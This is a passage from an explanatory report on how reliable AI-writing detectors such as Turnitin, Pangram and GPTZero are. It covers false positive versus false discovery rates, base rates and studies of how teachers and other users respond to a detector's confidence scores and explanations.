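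All of this holds only if the claimed error rate applies to the kind of text being checked. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 2 of the 165 blog passages but 16 of the 165 fiction passages. If AI wrote 5% of a batch of texts and the detector caught nearly all of them, a flag would be right about 81% of the time for blog passages and about 35% of the time for fiction. A magazine editor who relied on the detector's overall error rate would reject many stories written by people.

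The open-source model from Pangram's makers flagged far more old web pages than the 1% its threshold was meant to allow, so its flags on new pages are less reliable. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI text by August 2026, and the model catches roughly 72% of English AI text in a benchmark. If both figures hold for all the pages, a flag would be right 96% of the time at the intended 1% false positive rate, 83% at the 4.5% rate measured on old English-only pages, and 44% at the 28.5% rate measured on old bilingual pages.

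*Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several detectors on the same set of academic texts, written by non-native writers before ChatGPT, and found false positive rates ranging from under 1% to nearly 100%. A detector that flags every text multiplies the odds that a text is AI by 1, so a teacher learns nothing from its flag.

### Where a teacher can get a base rate

Detectors don't display a base rate, and most teachers have never measured one. A rough limit is available without it. Wrong flags can't outnumber *f* times the whole pile, so

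false discovery rate ≤ *f* ÷ (proportion of the pile that the detector flags).

If a detector with a 1% false positive rate flags 12% of the essays, at most about one flag in twelve is wrong.

The proportion of texts that are AI-written can change a lot within a single course. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* (2026) gives one teacher's figures for samples of about 50 reading responses per term. Pangram flagged none of the 278 from before ChatGPT. It labelled 6% as AI or Mixed in 2023, 26% in spring 2024 and 42% in autumn 2025. The figure fell to 6% in spring 2026, when the teacher told students that Pangram would check every response and gave zeros for AI writing.

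With a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human work, at most 2.4% of the flags in the 42% term would be wrong, compared with at most 17% in the term with enforcement. So if a policy discourages students from using AI, each remaining flag is weaker evidence, even though the teacher now attaches penalties to it. The teacher also doesn't know whether students stopped using AI or got better at hiding it. Pangram's claimed error rate is low enough that the weaker evidence hardly matters, but 278 human texts without a false flag don't establish that rate. A detector with a true rate of 1% would produce the same result about 6% of the time.

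Teachers also don't check essays at random. If they check only the essays that seem suspicious, the base rate among those essays is higher than in the class as a whole, though perhaps not by much. Isley and colleagues had five admissions officers judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had labelled AI. Of the essays the officers thought were probably AI, 68% had that label, so their hunches roughly doubled the odds. At a base rate of 5%, doubling the odds gives about 10%, and a flag from the 1% detector would then be right about 90% of the time instead of 82%. Even 90% is too high if the stiff, tidy sentences that made the reader suspicious also set off the detector, because then the hunch and the flag are partly the same evidence.

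### Turnitin's 4%

Turnitin appears to have made the moderator's mistake in its advice to teachers. Chechitelli put the sentence-level false positive rate at around 4% and explained it as a 4% chance that a person had written any given highlighted sentence. But a 4% false positive rate means that the detector highlights 4 of every 100 human-written sentences. The table shows the results for a batch of 10,000 sentences, assuming the detector catches 90% of the AI-written ones.

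| Share of sentences that are AI | AI sentences highlighted | Human sentences highlighted | Highlighted sentences that are human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 | 380 | 46% |
| 10% | 900 | 360 | 29% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 200 | 4% |

Chechitelli's explanation would therefore be correct if AI had written about half of everything students handed in. The company's counts from that month suggest a much smaller share. Turnitin (2023) reported that 9.6% of 38.5 million submissions contained more than 20% AI writing, and that 3.5% contained at least 80%. If we take the middle of each range, AI wrote about 6% of all student text, plus whatever it wrote in papers under 20%. At 6%, around four in ten highlighted sentences would be human.

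Few teachers would have kept using a tool that bad, so Turnitin may have measured a false discovery rate and called it a false positive rate. In the same 2023 update, where the 4% seems to originate, Turnitin wrote that a highlighted sentence may be human "4 times for every 100 highlighted sentences", which is a false discovery rate. In a later white paper, Turnitin (2024) reported a sentence-level false positive rate of 0.42% for the same first model, measured on 719,877 student papers from before 2019. That model caught 91% of AI sentences in a separate test. With those rates, the formula gives a false discovery rate of 4% when AI wrote about 10% of the sentences, which is close to the mix that Turnitin was seeing.

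This doesn't prove it, because the 0.42% comes from papers written entirely by people, and Turnitin says wrong highlights are more common in papers that mix human and AI writing. The 4% could be a real false positive rate for human sentences in mixed papers, in which case the explanation given to teachers was badly wrong.

If the 4% is a false discovery rate, it describes the mix of papers that Turnitin tested and won't hold for classes with a different mix. With the white paper's rates, 31% of highlighted sentences would be human-written in a class where AI wrote 1% of the sentences, and under 0.5% would be in a class where AI wrote half. The 4% would therefore be too low for a teacher with mostly honest students.

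The 2023 update also implies that at most 10% of the wrongly highlighted sentences were in papers with no AI writing. Of all the wrongly highlighted sentences, 54% were next to real AI writing, 26% were two sentences away from it and 10% were three sentences away.

Turnitin worded its claim about whole documents correctly. Its update says that a rate under 1% means the detector might flag one out of every 100 human-written documents. THE Journal repeated the claim in that form while reporting that educators were confused about the two statistics. The white paper illustrates the definition with a detector that flags 3 of 60 human papers and 30 of 40 AI papers. The detector's false positive rate is 3 out of 60, or 5%. Of the 33 flagged papers, 3 are human, so the false discovery rate is 9%.

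The same mistake appears in marketing. Turnitin's *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* puts its rate of under 1% beside the claim that "if we say there's AI writing, we're very sure there is". With the newer model's document figures, a 0.51% false positive rate and a 91% detection rate, a flag would be right about 90% of the time if AI wrote 5% of the papers, which some people would call very sure. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* makes a smaller error about its competitor, taking the 0.51% to mean that Turnitin will falsely flag 1 in every 200 student submissions. The rate applies only to submissions that students wrote themselves. If AI wrote 30% of 100,000 papers, Turnitin would wrongly flag about 360 of them, not the 500 that Pangram calculates.

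### Seventy honest essays

The calculations so far cover a single check, but students submit work for years. Ardito (2023), in *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments*, considers an honest student who submits 70 pieces during a degree, each with a 1% chance of a false flag. The chance of no false flags is 0.99⁷⁰, or 49.5%, so the chance of at least one is 50.5%. At Turnitin's rate of 0.51%, the chance of at least one is 30%, and at a rate of 1 in 10,000 it is 0.7%.

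The romance moderator estimates that everything Stephen King has published would come to about 32,000 segments, and that Pangram would wrongly flag about three of them. A forum that bans authors over a single flagged segment is therefore more likely to ban people who have written more.

The risk of a false flag probably varies between students, though Ardito assumes it is uniform. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, gives each student their own false positive rate, which depends on how they write. The published rate is the average of these. If 1,000 honest students each write 70 essays and the average rate is 1%, there will be about 700 false flags however the risk is spread, but which students get them depends on the spread.

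| | Every student at 1% | 900 students at 0.1%, 100 students at 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Students with at least one false flag | 505 | 161 |
| Average false flags per student | 0.7 | 0.07 for the 900, 6.4 for the 100 |

When the risk of a false flag is uneven, fewer honest students are ever flagged, but some are flagged repeatedly. If each essay carried a separate 1% risk, about one honest student in 13,000 would get six or more flags in 70 essays, so a disciplinary panel would reasonably conclude that six flags weren't chance. Yet six is an ordinary number for the hundred students whose style sets off the detector, so repeated flags are strong evidence against bad luck but do little to rule out the student's normal writing style as the cause.

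Garland also proves that, under certain conditions, no detector can avoid false accusations. Let *q* be the fraction of students whose writing is within a distance *δ* of AI text. The distance is the total variation, the largest possible difference between how often the student and the AI produce any given set of texts. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so it must flag these students' work at a rate no more than *δ* below its rate for AI text. Averaged over everyone,

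false positive rate ≥ *q* × (*d* − *δ*).

In Garland's example, 10% of students write within 0.05 of AI text and the detector catches 80% of AI work. The false positive rate is then at least 7.5%, which means at least 750 false accusations if 10,000 students each submit one honest essay.

The theorem is sound, but the figure of 10% for students who write within 0.05 of AI text looks far too high. Applying the same formula to Turnitin's document figures gives at most about 0.6%. Garland supports the 10% partly with the 2023 finding that detectors misjudged essays by second-language writers. But that finding shows that those detectors were poor, since a bad detector can flag people whose writing a better one easily separates from AI text. Garland does say that nobody has measured these quantities and that the example is only illustrative.

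A related limit still applies to improved detectors. If even one student writes within 0.05 of AI text, a university that promises every student a false positive rate under 1% can catch at most 6% of AI work. A low average false positive rate doesn't rule out such a student, and neither do equal averages across groups. The Turnitin white paper reports false positive rates of 0.86% for English learners and 0.87% for native speakers, which are reassuring about the groups but are weak evidence about any one writer in them.

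Running the same essay through the same detector again adds no evidence. A different detector can help if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Visokay and colleagues tested this on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, where nearly every flag was a mistake. Their two open detectors both flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. On pages like those, requiring both detectors to flag a text multiplies their false positive rates, so two rates of 1% would become 1 in 10,000. Requiring both flags also misses more AI text, and the result may not hold for student essays.

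### False flags on real admissions essays

Isley and colleagues' data show how false flags add up over several texts by one person. They studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025, each with at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. The 2022 deadline was the day after ChatGPT's release, so they treated every essay from 2020 to 2022 as human-written and any flag on those essays as a false positive. The table gives the lowest and highest yearly rates for those three years. The detectors were GPTZero 3.9 and Pangram 3.1, both since replaced.

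| What counts as AI use | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "Mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "Mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram "AI" or "Mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

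Accepting lower confidence raised GPTZero's rates a little, and counting "Mixed" results as flags raised them a lot. Including "Mixed" raised Pangram's rate even more, from 0.5% of applicants in 2022 under the strict rule to nearly one in eight, none of whom could plausibly have used ChatGPT. An admissions office that bans all AI use might well choose the looser rule, since a "Mixed" essay would break the ban.

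The figures also allow a rough test of whether false flags are concentrated on the same people. In 2020 GPTZero's loosest rule flagged 1.4% of essays. If each of an applicant's five essays had that chance of being flagged independently, 6.8% of applicants would have at least one flag. The observed share was 6.4%. If a tenth of applicants received 91% of the flags, as in the uneven example above, the share would be about 5.6%. The standard error is 0.6 points, so five essays per applicant are too few to distinguish the two cases, though the difference might be obvious over seventy.

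The essay question may affect a detector's result as much as the writer does. In 2022, leaving out one essay, whose question the programme later changed, lowered the share of applicants GPTZero flagged as AI with high confidence from 1.4% to 0.8%, though both figures represent few applicants. Stray text also affects results. When Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay questions and leftover formatting before the final checks, the label changed on 1,015 essays across all six years, 865 of them from AI to not AI. A teacher who pastes in a whole file, including the assignment question, leaves this text in.

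For their main analysis, Isley and colleagues used only high-confidence "AI" verdicts from GPTZero, which wrongly flagged 0.8% of applicants on average before ChatGPT. In 2023 that rule flagged 21.8% of applicants. If honest applicants still faced the 0.8% risk, at most 3.7% of the flagged ones were honest. A looser Pangram rule, which also counted "Mixed" verdicts, flagged 47.1% that year. At its earlier error rates, between 13% and 25% of those applicants could have been honest. By 2025 the same GPTZero rule flagged 56.1% of applicants, so under the same assumption at most 1.4% of those flagged were honest.

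## How people respond to displayed confidence and explanations

Someone who knows a detector's error rate and has a rough base rate can work out how far to trust a flag, but most users have only the percentage, the verdict and the colours. Researchers have hardly studied how users respond to these. There seems to be only one published experiment, from July 2026, in which teachers saw a detector's report and researchers measured how it changed their judgment of a student's work. A few small studies have tested whether people can use a text detector's explanations. Most of the evidence on displayed confidence comes from other tasks, such as forecasting rain, solving puzzles and catching liars, and some of it applies to AI detectors better than the rest.

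### Accepting advice without deciding better

In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, people who saw how confident an AI system was in each recommendation accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, explain why. People struggled with the same cases as the system, so their own judgment didn't help when a low score made them rely on it. A teacher could easily end up in the same position when a detector rates a stiff 200-word answer "uncertain", because all she can do with the text is reread it.

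Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) compared the effects of the confidence attached to each prediction with those of the system's overall accuracy, both as stated and as people observed it. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, report that in that study, confidence had almost no effect on trust in the system. Poelitz and colleagues write that it did affect whether people believed a particular answer. The two accounts are compatible, since someone can believe a 95% answer more than a 60% one without trusting the system more. Both agree that observed accuracy mattered more, but a detector's users rarely get to see it.

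Nizri and colleagues tested whether calibrating a model's probabilities changes people's decisions. In one experiment, 150 American online workers in five groups imagined planning an outdoor activity. They saw a neural network's forecast for each of 20 days, rated how likely they were to cancel, and then found out whether it had rained. One group saw the network's raw probabilities, with an expected calibration error of 0.089, and another saw calibrated ones, with an error of 0.008. A second experiment used loan applications. Calibration alone didn't make people's decisions follow the predictions more closely, and reported trust was about the same in every group.

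Adding a correction from prospect theory, a model of how people perceive gains, losses and probabilities, did make a difference. In this theory, people treat a stated probability *p* as if it were

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ ÷ (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ),

and Nizri and colleagues used a published value of 0.71 for γ among Americans. A stated 90% then feels like 79%, 99% feels like 95%, and 1% feels like nearly 4%. If the real chance is 79%, the system should therefore display 90%. With this correction, decisions tracked the predictions more closely than in any other group.

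But this measures whether people followed the number, and there is no right answer to whether to cancel a picnic over a 40% chance of rain. Inflating the number would also be a poor idea for an AI detector, because people copy it into emails and misconduct files. An inflated 90% might lead a teacher to act as though the chance were 79%, but it would mislead a disciplinary panel that took it literally.

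Poelitz and colleagues tested whether people could tell when an AI model had made a mistake. Their 210 participants saw recordings in which the model picked puzzle pieces from a person's descriptions, and judged whether it had picked the right one. Participants who saw only the model's ordinary messages accepted 78% of the wrong choices and did no better than chance at telling right choices from wrong ones. Another group saw messages that described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about the wrong choices. This group accepted 36% of the wrong choices and 74% of the right ones.

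The researchers had placed those doubts knowing which choices were wrong. When they instead placed doubts according to the model's own uncertainty, which was barely better than chance at picking out errors, people deferred to them but made no better decisions. A detector's confidence word also comes from its model's own uncertainty, so its usefulness depends on how well that uncertainty picks out errors. GPTZero's published error rates suggest that its confidence words pick out errors fairly well on the company's own test data. Pangram's rating failed to pick out the error on deBoer's passage.

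### Learning what a displayed number is worth

People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated system if they get to see when it is wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched moving coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's guess at which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that guess. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots and the AI was right half the time, so participants could not check a guess by looking and could learn only what the AI's confidence meant.

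Each person saw one of four kinds of confidence. The reversed kind was higher when the AI was wrong.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end of the experiment, people had almost fully corrected for confidence that was too high or too low. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for, and 44% of that group never got reliably above chance, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Someone who sees a raw Binoculars score without knowing that low means AI has a similar problem, though one sentence on the screen explaining the scale would solve it.

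Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If the AI displays confidence *c*, a person believes that it is right with probability *v*, where

log(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how much they respond to its confidence. On average, people started with *b* at 0.60 and *w* at 0.69, so they took a displayed 50% to mean 65% and a displayed 90% to mean 89%. After each trial, the person compares the outcome *g* (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with their belief, and adjusts both quantities:

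- *b* changes by α × (*g* − *v*)
- *w* changes by α × (*g* − *v*) × log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*))

The learning rate α sets how far one surprise moves them. With α at 0.18 for both, a single wrong answer shown with 90% confidence would lower the person's interpretation of "90%" from 89% to 76%. The actual learning rates varied between people and with whether the AI was right or wrong.

People who trust a detector slightly too much will continue to do so if they never learn whether its verdicts were right. Most users of consumer detectors are in this position. A teacher who runs an essay through GPTZero usually doesn't find out who wrote it, and the feedback she does get is lopsided. Suppose she confronts 100 flagged students, 80 of whom used AI. If half of those 80 confess and none of the 20 honest students can prove their innocence, she has 40 confirmed hits and no confirmed mistakes. The detector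 would look perfect to her, even though one in five of the students it flagged was honest. She gets even less feedback on "Human" verdicts, since students who used AI undetected have no reason to tell her.

Li and Steyvers also used a far clearer signal than any detector gives. When the AI's confidence was too high, a displayed 60% was almost always wrong and a displayed 90% almost always right. A teacher can get feedback by testing a detector on writing of known origin, as the instructor with 278 reading responses from before ChatGPT did. But fifty trials, which were enough for people to learn in the dot task, are too few for a detector that rarely errs. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag none of fifty human essays about 60% of the time.

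People also learn outside the laboratory when answers come quickly. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) paired 23 experienced trivia players with 16 AI agents over 24 competitive matches. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, then saw two AI answers with confidence scores and explanations before making a final decision. Their error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. They could also silence an AI teammate that kept buzzing in with wrong answers, and doing so raised the scores of eight of the nine teams.

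The AI's stated confidence was much less useful to the players. When they disagreed with the AI, using its confidence to choose between the answers would have worked about as well as guessing. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence and another answered nitrogen with 87%. Nitrogen was correct, and the players could check this by counting the elements.

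### Explanations that persuade

Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations could make people accept AI recommendations more often without improving their performance beyond what confidence scores alone achieved, according to a summary by Poelitz and colleagues. Designers often hope that explanations will help people catch a system's mistakes. Experiments from 2026 show that the effect of explanations depends heavily on the task.

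Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 people to work out the missing panel in visual puzzles. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, either a heatmap over the image or a paragraph from a language model. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, then fell to 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61 and then up to 3.81. The explanation made people more confident in their answers but did not make them more accurate.

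A follow-up tested 100 people on similar puzzles, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Every group that saw the AI's answer did far better than people working alone, but adding heatmaps, written explanations or probabilities did not measurably improve results further. People who read a language model's explanation corrected 16% of the AI's errors, while those who saw its probabilities corrected 38%, but the groups were small and this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

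In the third experiment, 80 people worked on logic questions from the American law school admission test, and the explanations helped them a great deal. The AI was again right 60% of the time.

| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
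| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

One likely reason for the difference is that readers can check a written argument about a written question line by line against the question, while a paragraph about shapes in a grid is harder to check. Even the best group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

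The last column follows from the others. If the AI is right with probability *p*, people agree with its right answers at rate *a*, and they correct its wrong answers at rate *r*, then

overall accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r*.

For the best group, that is 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475, or 72.5%. People with the same *a* and *r* would improve on the AI only if it was right less than about 81% of the time. Above that, they would reject more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. The 81% is only a rough guide, because people would probably behave differently with a more accurate AI, but it shows why good detectors are hard to improve on. If a detector is right on 98% of essays, a teacher who overrules one correct verdict in ten does more harm than good.

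Explanations from a language model can also make errors harder to catch. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed people answers that an AI had extracted from news articles about threatened animals, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group checked them against the whole article, another against the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third against a language model's explanation. People who read the explanations checked quickly, but they accepted more of the AI's answers and caught fewer errors. The three paragraphs also saved time, and people who used them judged about as well as those with the full article.

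The researchers had told the model to justify every answer it received, including wrong ones. It sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway, but a model with this instruction will usually produce reasons for the answer it is given. The training examples for TELL came from a similar instruction.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) had non-experts judge claims with help from an AI fact-checker, varying the type of explanation, how certain the AI was and whether it was right. Participants could open the underlying evidence at any time and relied on it in every condition. They opened it less often when they had a written explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed flawed or incomplete.

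AI detectors have no evidence of this kind for a teacher to open. When Turnitin highlights a sentence for plagiarism, the teacher can click through to the source and compare the two. An AI highlight in the same report has no source to link to, so the teacher has only the sentence itself to judge. TELL's note about the impossible club numbers was an exception, because a teacher could check it by adding them up. Gor and colleagues saw the same advantage in the trivia matches, where explanations that cited specific clues from the question made players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

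### Explanations from AI-text detectors

The best-known case of coloured text helping people spot AI writing is GLTR, a tool from 2019. It uses a language model to rank every possible next word in a text, then colours the word that actually comes next: green if it was in the top 10, yellow in the top 100, red in the top 1,000 and purple if it ranked lower. The colours show how predictable each word was to the model, not a classification or a word's influence on a verdict. Text generators of the time mostly chose high-ranking words, so their output was largely green and yellow. Human writers used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as the generators did.

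Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) tested GLTR, a tool that colours text, on 35 students in a natural language processing class. The students judged five texts without colours, had a short tutorial, then judged five more with colours. Each set contained two passages from the New York Times, two by GPT-2 and one by Heliograf, the Washington Post's automated reporting system. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%.

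The students' accuracy rose from 54% to 72% when the text was coloured. Part of that gain is probably real, since the colours gave them information they didn't otherwise have. But the coloured round always came second, so the 18 points also include any benefit from practice and from the tutorial, which showed them a real and a generated passage side by side. Three of every five texts were generated, so a student who called everything fake would have scored 60%, which is 6 points better than the students did without the colours and 12 points worse than they did with them. The generators were also primitive by current standards, and the students had learned what the colours meant just before using them, which few users of a consumer detector have done.

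Later studies used detectors that explain their verdicts, with poor results. Schoenegger and colleagues studied 36 computer science students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates. The students looked at a detector's decisions on one set of texts and predicted its decisions on another. They then saw explanations for the decisions on the first set and predicted the second set again.

| Explanation method | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
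|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% |
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% |

The small gains for SHAP and Anchor could easily be due to chance, but the loss for LIME was statistically significant. On average, the students still agreed that LIME helped them understand the detector. Schoenegger and colleagues advise against building the current forms of these methods into tools for untrained users.

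The study tested whether students understood the detector, but a teacher needs to know whether the verdict in front of her is wrong. In *ExaGPT* (Koike, Kaneko and colleagues, 2025), four people with training in natural language processing saw a detector's verdict and its evidence and judged whether the verdict was correct. Each detector had 96 verdicts, half of them wrong, so guessing would score 50%.

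| Detector and the evidence it displayed | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa, with words marked by SHAP | 47.9% |
| DNA-GPT, with overlaps between the text and an AI's rewriting of it | 53.1% |
| A classifier built on GLTR's features | 57.3% |
| ExaGPT, with similar phrases from known human and AI texts | 61.5% |

With 96 verdicts, a score needs to be around 60% before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only ExaGPT scored that high, and it beat the GLTR-based classifier by just four verdicts. Influence highlights on a fine-tuned classifier, the closest thing here to what a commercial product shows, did not help these specialists spot the classifier's errors.

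Even ExaGPT's 61.5% helps little when the detector is accurate. If people recognise right and wrong verdicts equally well, at 61.5% for each, their doubt multiplies the odds that a verdict is wrong by 61.5 ÷ 38.5, or 1.6. If 2% of all verdicts are wrong, then about 3% of the verdicts people doubt are wrong. The other 97% are correct verdicts that people doubted after seeing the display.

### Teachers and a detector's report

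Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese course paper on online education, which the researchers had written to be of middling quality. Before reading it, each teacher saw a report from an invented detector, AcademicCheck, that put the paper's AI content at either 7% or 87%. For half of each group, the paper also had four conventional-sounding sentences in red, and the report's wording drew attention to them. The teachers then marked the paper and rated it on several scales from 1 to 7.

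| Report | Mark out of 100 | Language | Logical structure | Belief that AI was involved | Inclination to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, no red | 73.3 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 7%, red | 71.9 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 87%, no red | 60.6 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| 87%, red | 51.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The higher percentage lowered the paper's mark by nearly 13 points, and red highlighting lowered it by another 9 when the percentage was high. At 7%, red highlighting made no reliable difference to the mark but lowered the rating for language. This is another reason for Turnitin to hide its highlights on results under 20%. "Inclination to intervene" combined three responses, such as requiring a revision or asking the student to explain how they wrote the paper.

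Some of the lost marks could be defensible, since a teacher who believes that AI wrote a paper has reason to mark down its originality. But whether the argument is logical doesn't depend on who wrote it, and the rating for logical structure fell from 4.5 to 2.9 on identical text. The teachers may not have judged structure separately, though. Their ratings for originality, language and structure were so closely correlated that Du and colleagues treat them as parts of one overall impression.

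The teachers also seem to have read the number as the probability that AI was involved. If 1 on the belief scale stands for 0% and 7 for 100%, those who saw 87% without red were about 82% convinced, and those who saw 7% were about 21% convinced. But AcademicCheck's figure was for "AI content", which sounds like a share of the paper, while the scale measured how likely teachers thought it was that AI had been involved at all. If the figure is a share, both 7% and 87% mean that the detector found some AI content, so the two groups' answers should have been much closer.

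The study used only one paper, in Chinese, and two extreme percentages, and only 16 of the teachers had ever used an AI detector. No group marked the paper without a report, so it is unclear whether the 87% score lowered the marks or the 7% score raised them by suggesting that the student wrote the paper. The effect was about two and a half times the usual spread of marks within a group, which is suspiciously large for an online experiment. The teachers knew nothing about the student and had little else to go on, and Du and colleagues expect a smaller effect in real classrooms. The direction of the effect is still hard to dispute, because all the teachers marked the same paper and were randomly assigned a report.

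An experiment on lie detection found people much less willing to believe an AI when it accused someone of lying. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people read short accounts of operations, car accidents and missed deadlines, each true or false. A slider beside each account showed the verdict of an invented AI lie detector, from a confident "lie" to a confident "truth". People knew whether the detector was 54% or 89% accurate, and gave their own verdict on an identical slider.

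On a 100-point scale, people using the detector moved its accusations of lying about 19 points toward "truthful", but moved its "truthful" verdicts only about 5 points toward "lying". The more confident the accusation, the further they moved it. The scale explains part of this, since someone who always chose the midpoint would also move confident verdicts further. But it can't explain all of it, because the changes grew with confidence only for accusations. This scepticism made results worse when the detector was accurate: the accurate detector had an AUROC of 0.90 on its own, but people using it had one of 0.76.

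Loconte and colleagues suggest that people presume honesty and dislike calling someone a liar. Teachers may be more willing to suspect AI use because so many students use AI, and because marking a paper down is easier than making an accusation. Loconte and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by von Schenk and colleagues in which people who chose to see a lie detector's predictions were more likely to follow its accusations than people who saw them without asking. The same could be true of people who paste an essay into Pangram, since they have also chosen to ask for a verdict.

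### Knowing something the detector doesn't

People help a detector most when they have information it lacks, and few readers can get this from the text alone. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants, unaided, identified AI-written personal profiles 50–52% of the time, and another study in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Those results are for older models. People who use language models daily for their own writing have done better, identifying AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy and pointing to specific cues in the text.

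*Harnessing AI in Secondary Education to Enhance Writing Competence*, a 2024 review, describes two studies in which neither new nor experienced teachers could reliably tell ChatGPT's work from students', though both groups were overly confident that they could. Confidence also affects how people use advice. In Cohen and colleagues' first puzzle experiment, each extra point of initial confidence on the five-point scale went with about 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer. A teacher who is sure that a student wrote an essay may therefore dismiss a correct flag, even though her certainty is poor evidence of who wrote it.

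People and software can notice different things in deepfakes, which are video, images or audio that AI has faked or altered. In *Is this real?*, an algorithm was excellent at recognising AI-generated photographs of faces, while people performed at chance. People did better than a different algorithm on videos, perhaps because they could use movement. Combining human and algorithmic judgments should therefore beat either alone, but showing people an algorithm's score doesn't guarantee that improvement.

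Groh and colleagues ran the best-known test in 2022. Several thousand people judged whether a video was a deepfake, saw a model's estimated probability, and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 66% to 73%, according to *Diverse Misinformation* (2022). The model alone was right on 78% of those videos, according to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), so people would have done better still by copying it. A reanalysis, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), found one reason people did worse than the model. Some faces in the videos flickered, and the model made good use of the signs of this. People used those signs much less well even after seeing the model's probability, which didn't show them where to look.

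A detector's advice can also lead people to abandon correct answers. *PITCH* (2024) tested 100 people on real and faked voice recordings, and the detector's help raised their overall accuracy. But in 216 of the 726 cases (29.8%) where the person was right and the detector was wrong, the person switched to the wrong answer. When the two agreed, people became more confident whether or not they were right.

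People who use detectors often have separate information about who wrote a text, though it rarely comes from the text itself. A teacher may have the student's earlier essays, a file with its editing history, or half an hour to talk with the student about the argument. When AI wrote 5% of the essays, a flag from the 1% detector in the earlier example is right 82% of the time. If the teacher rereads a flagged essay with evidence as useful as ExaGPT's and comes away doubting the flag, the chance that AI wrote it drops from 82% to about 74%. Suppose instead that she opens the editing history and finds three evenings of false starts and rewritten paragraphs, and that such a history is 20 times as common among students who wrote their own essays as among those who used AI (an invented figure). The chance then drops from 82% to 18%.

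## What happens when a detector result is used as evidence

A teacher who runs an essay through a detector sees the whole report, but the people who later judge the student usually see only what she passes on. That may be a number in an email, a screenshot or, less often, a link to the saved result.

Of the results a detector displays, a number loses the most context when someone copies it into an email. Suppose the email reads "the software found 92% AI". From Pangram, that would be a share of the text, and from GPTZero a probability that AI wrote all of it. The head of department who gets the email can't tell which it is, how long the essay was, or what confidence word appeared beside the figure. Someone who never opens the product is also unlikely to see the makers' warnings. GPTZero advises against punishing anyone over a single scan, Turnitin recommends a conversation, and Popular Science's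 *Do AI detectors really work* mentions a disclaimer from Scribbr, a free detector, that such tools aren't always fully reliable.

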